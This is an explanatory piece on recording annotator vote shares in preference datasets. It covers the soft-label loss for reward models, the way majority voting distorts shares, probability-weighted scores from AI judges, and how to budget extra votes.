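Most preference datasets keep only the winner of each pair, so a 6–4 vote and a 9–1 vote look the same. A developer who records the share $v$ of annotators who chose reply A can train on it directly with

$$-\big[\,v\log\sigma(m) + (1-v)\log\sigma(-m)\,\big]$$

where $m$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B. This loss is lowest at $m = \log\frac{v}{1-v}$, which is 0.4 for the 6–4 vote and 2.2 for the 9–1 vote. With only the winner on record, the ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whichever vote it was.

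A single vote per pair from a random annotator still gives the correct share of people who prefer each kind of reply, on average over many similar pairs. Taking the majority of several votes distorts that share. When 60% of people prefer a certain kind of reply, a majority of five annotators prefers it 68% of the time, and larger panels exaggerate the preference further.

A vote share doesn't show how strongly people feel. Asking each annotator whether a reply is slightly or much better would help, although annotators differ in what they call "much better". Recording who voted would also let a developer see whether votes split by age, country or religion.

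AI judges can report their confidence as well. Melikidze and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of using the single score the judge would have written. A judge that puts 60% on a score of 4 and 40% on a score of 5 therefore gives 4.4. On UltraFeedback, the written scores favoured the dataset's preferred reply in 75.4% of pairs, tied in 14.7% and favoured the other reply in about 10%. The averaged scores removed the ties but favoured the preferred reply in only 76.7% of pairs, so disagreement with the dataset rose to about 23%. This suggests that many of the ties contained no reliable preference and would have been better left as ties. On another test, though, the averaged scores agreed with people slightly more often than the written scores did. Having the judge reason before scoring made it overconfident, and in 88% of cases it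 put practically all its probability on one score for every criterion. The preference pairs used for DPO still record only which reply won.

Collecting five votes on each of 10,000 pairs would take 50,000 votes. Collecting one vote on every pair and four more on the 1,000 that look most doubtful would take 14,000. Some of the extra votes should go to randomly chosen pairs, because choosing only doubtful pairs would miss errors that the reward model makes with confidence.

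RLHF can still turn a 6–4 preference into near certainty when the votes are recorded. But a developer who has the votes can find such prompts and write training replies that offer both options or ask the user which they want.
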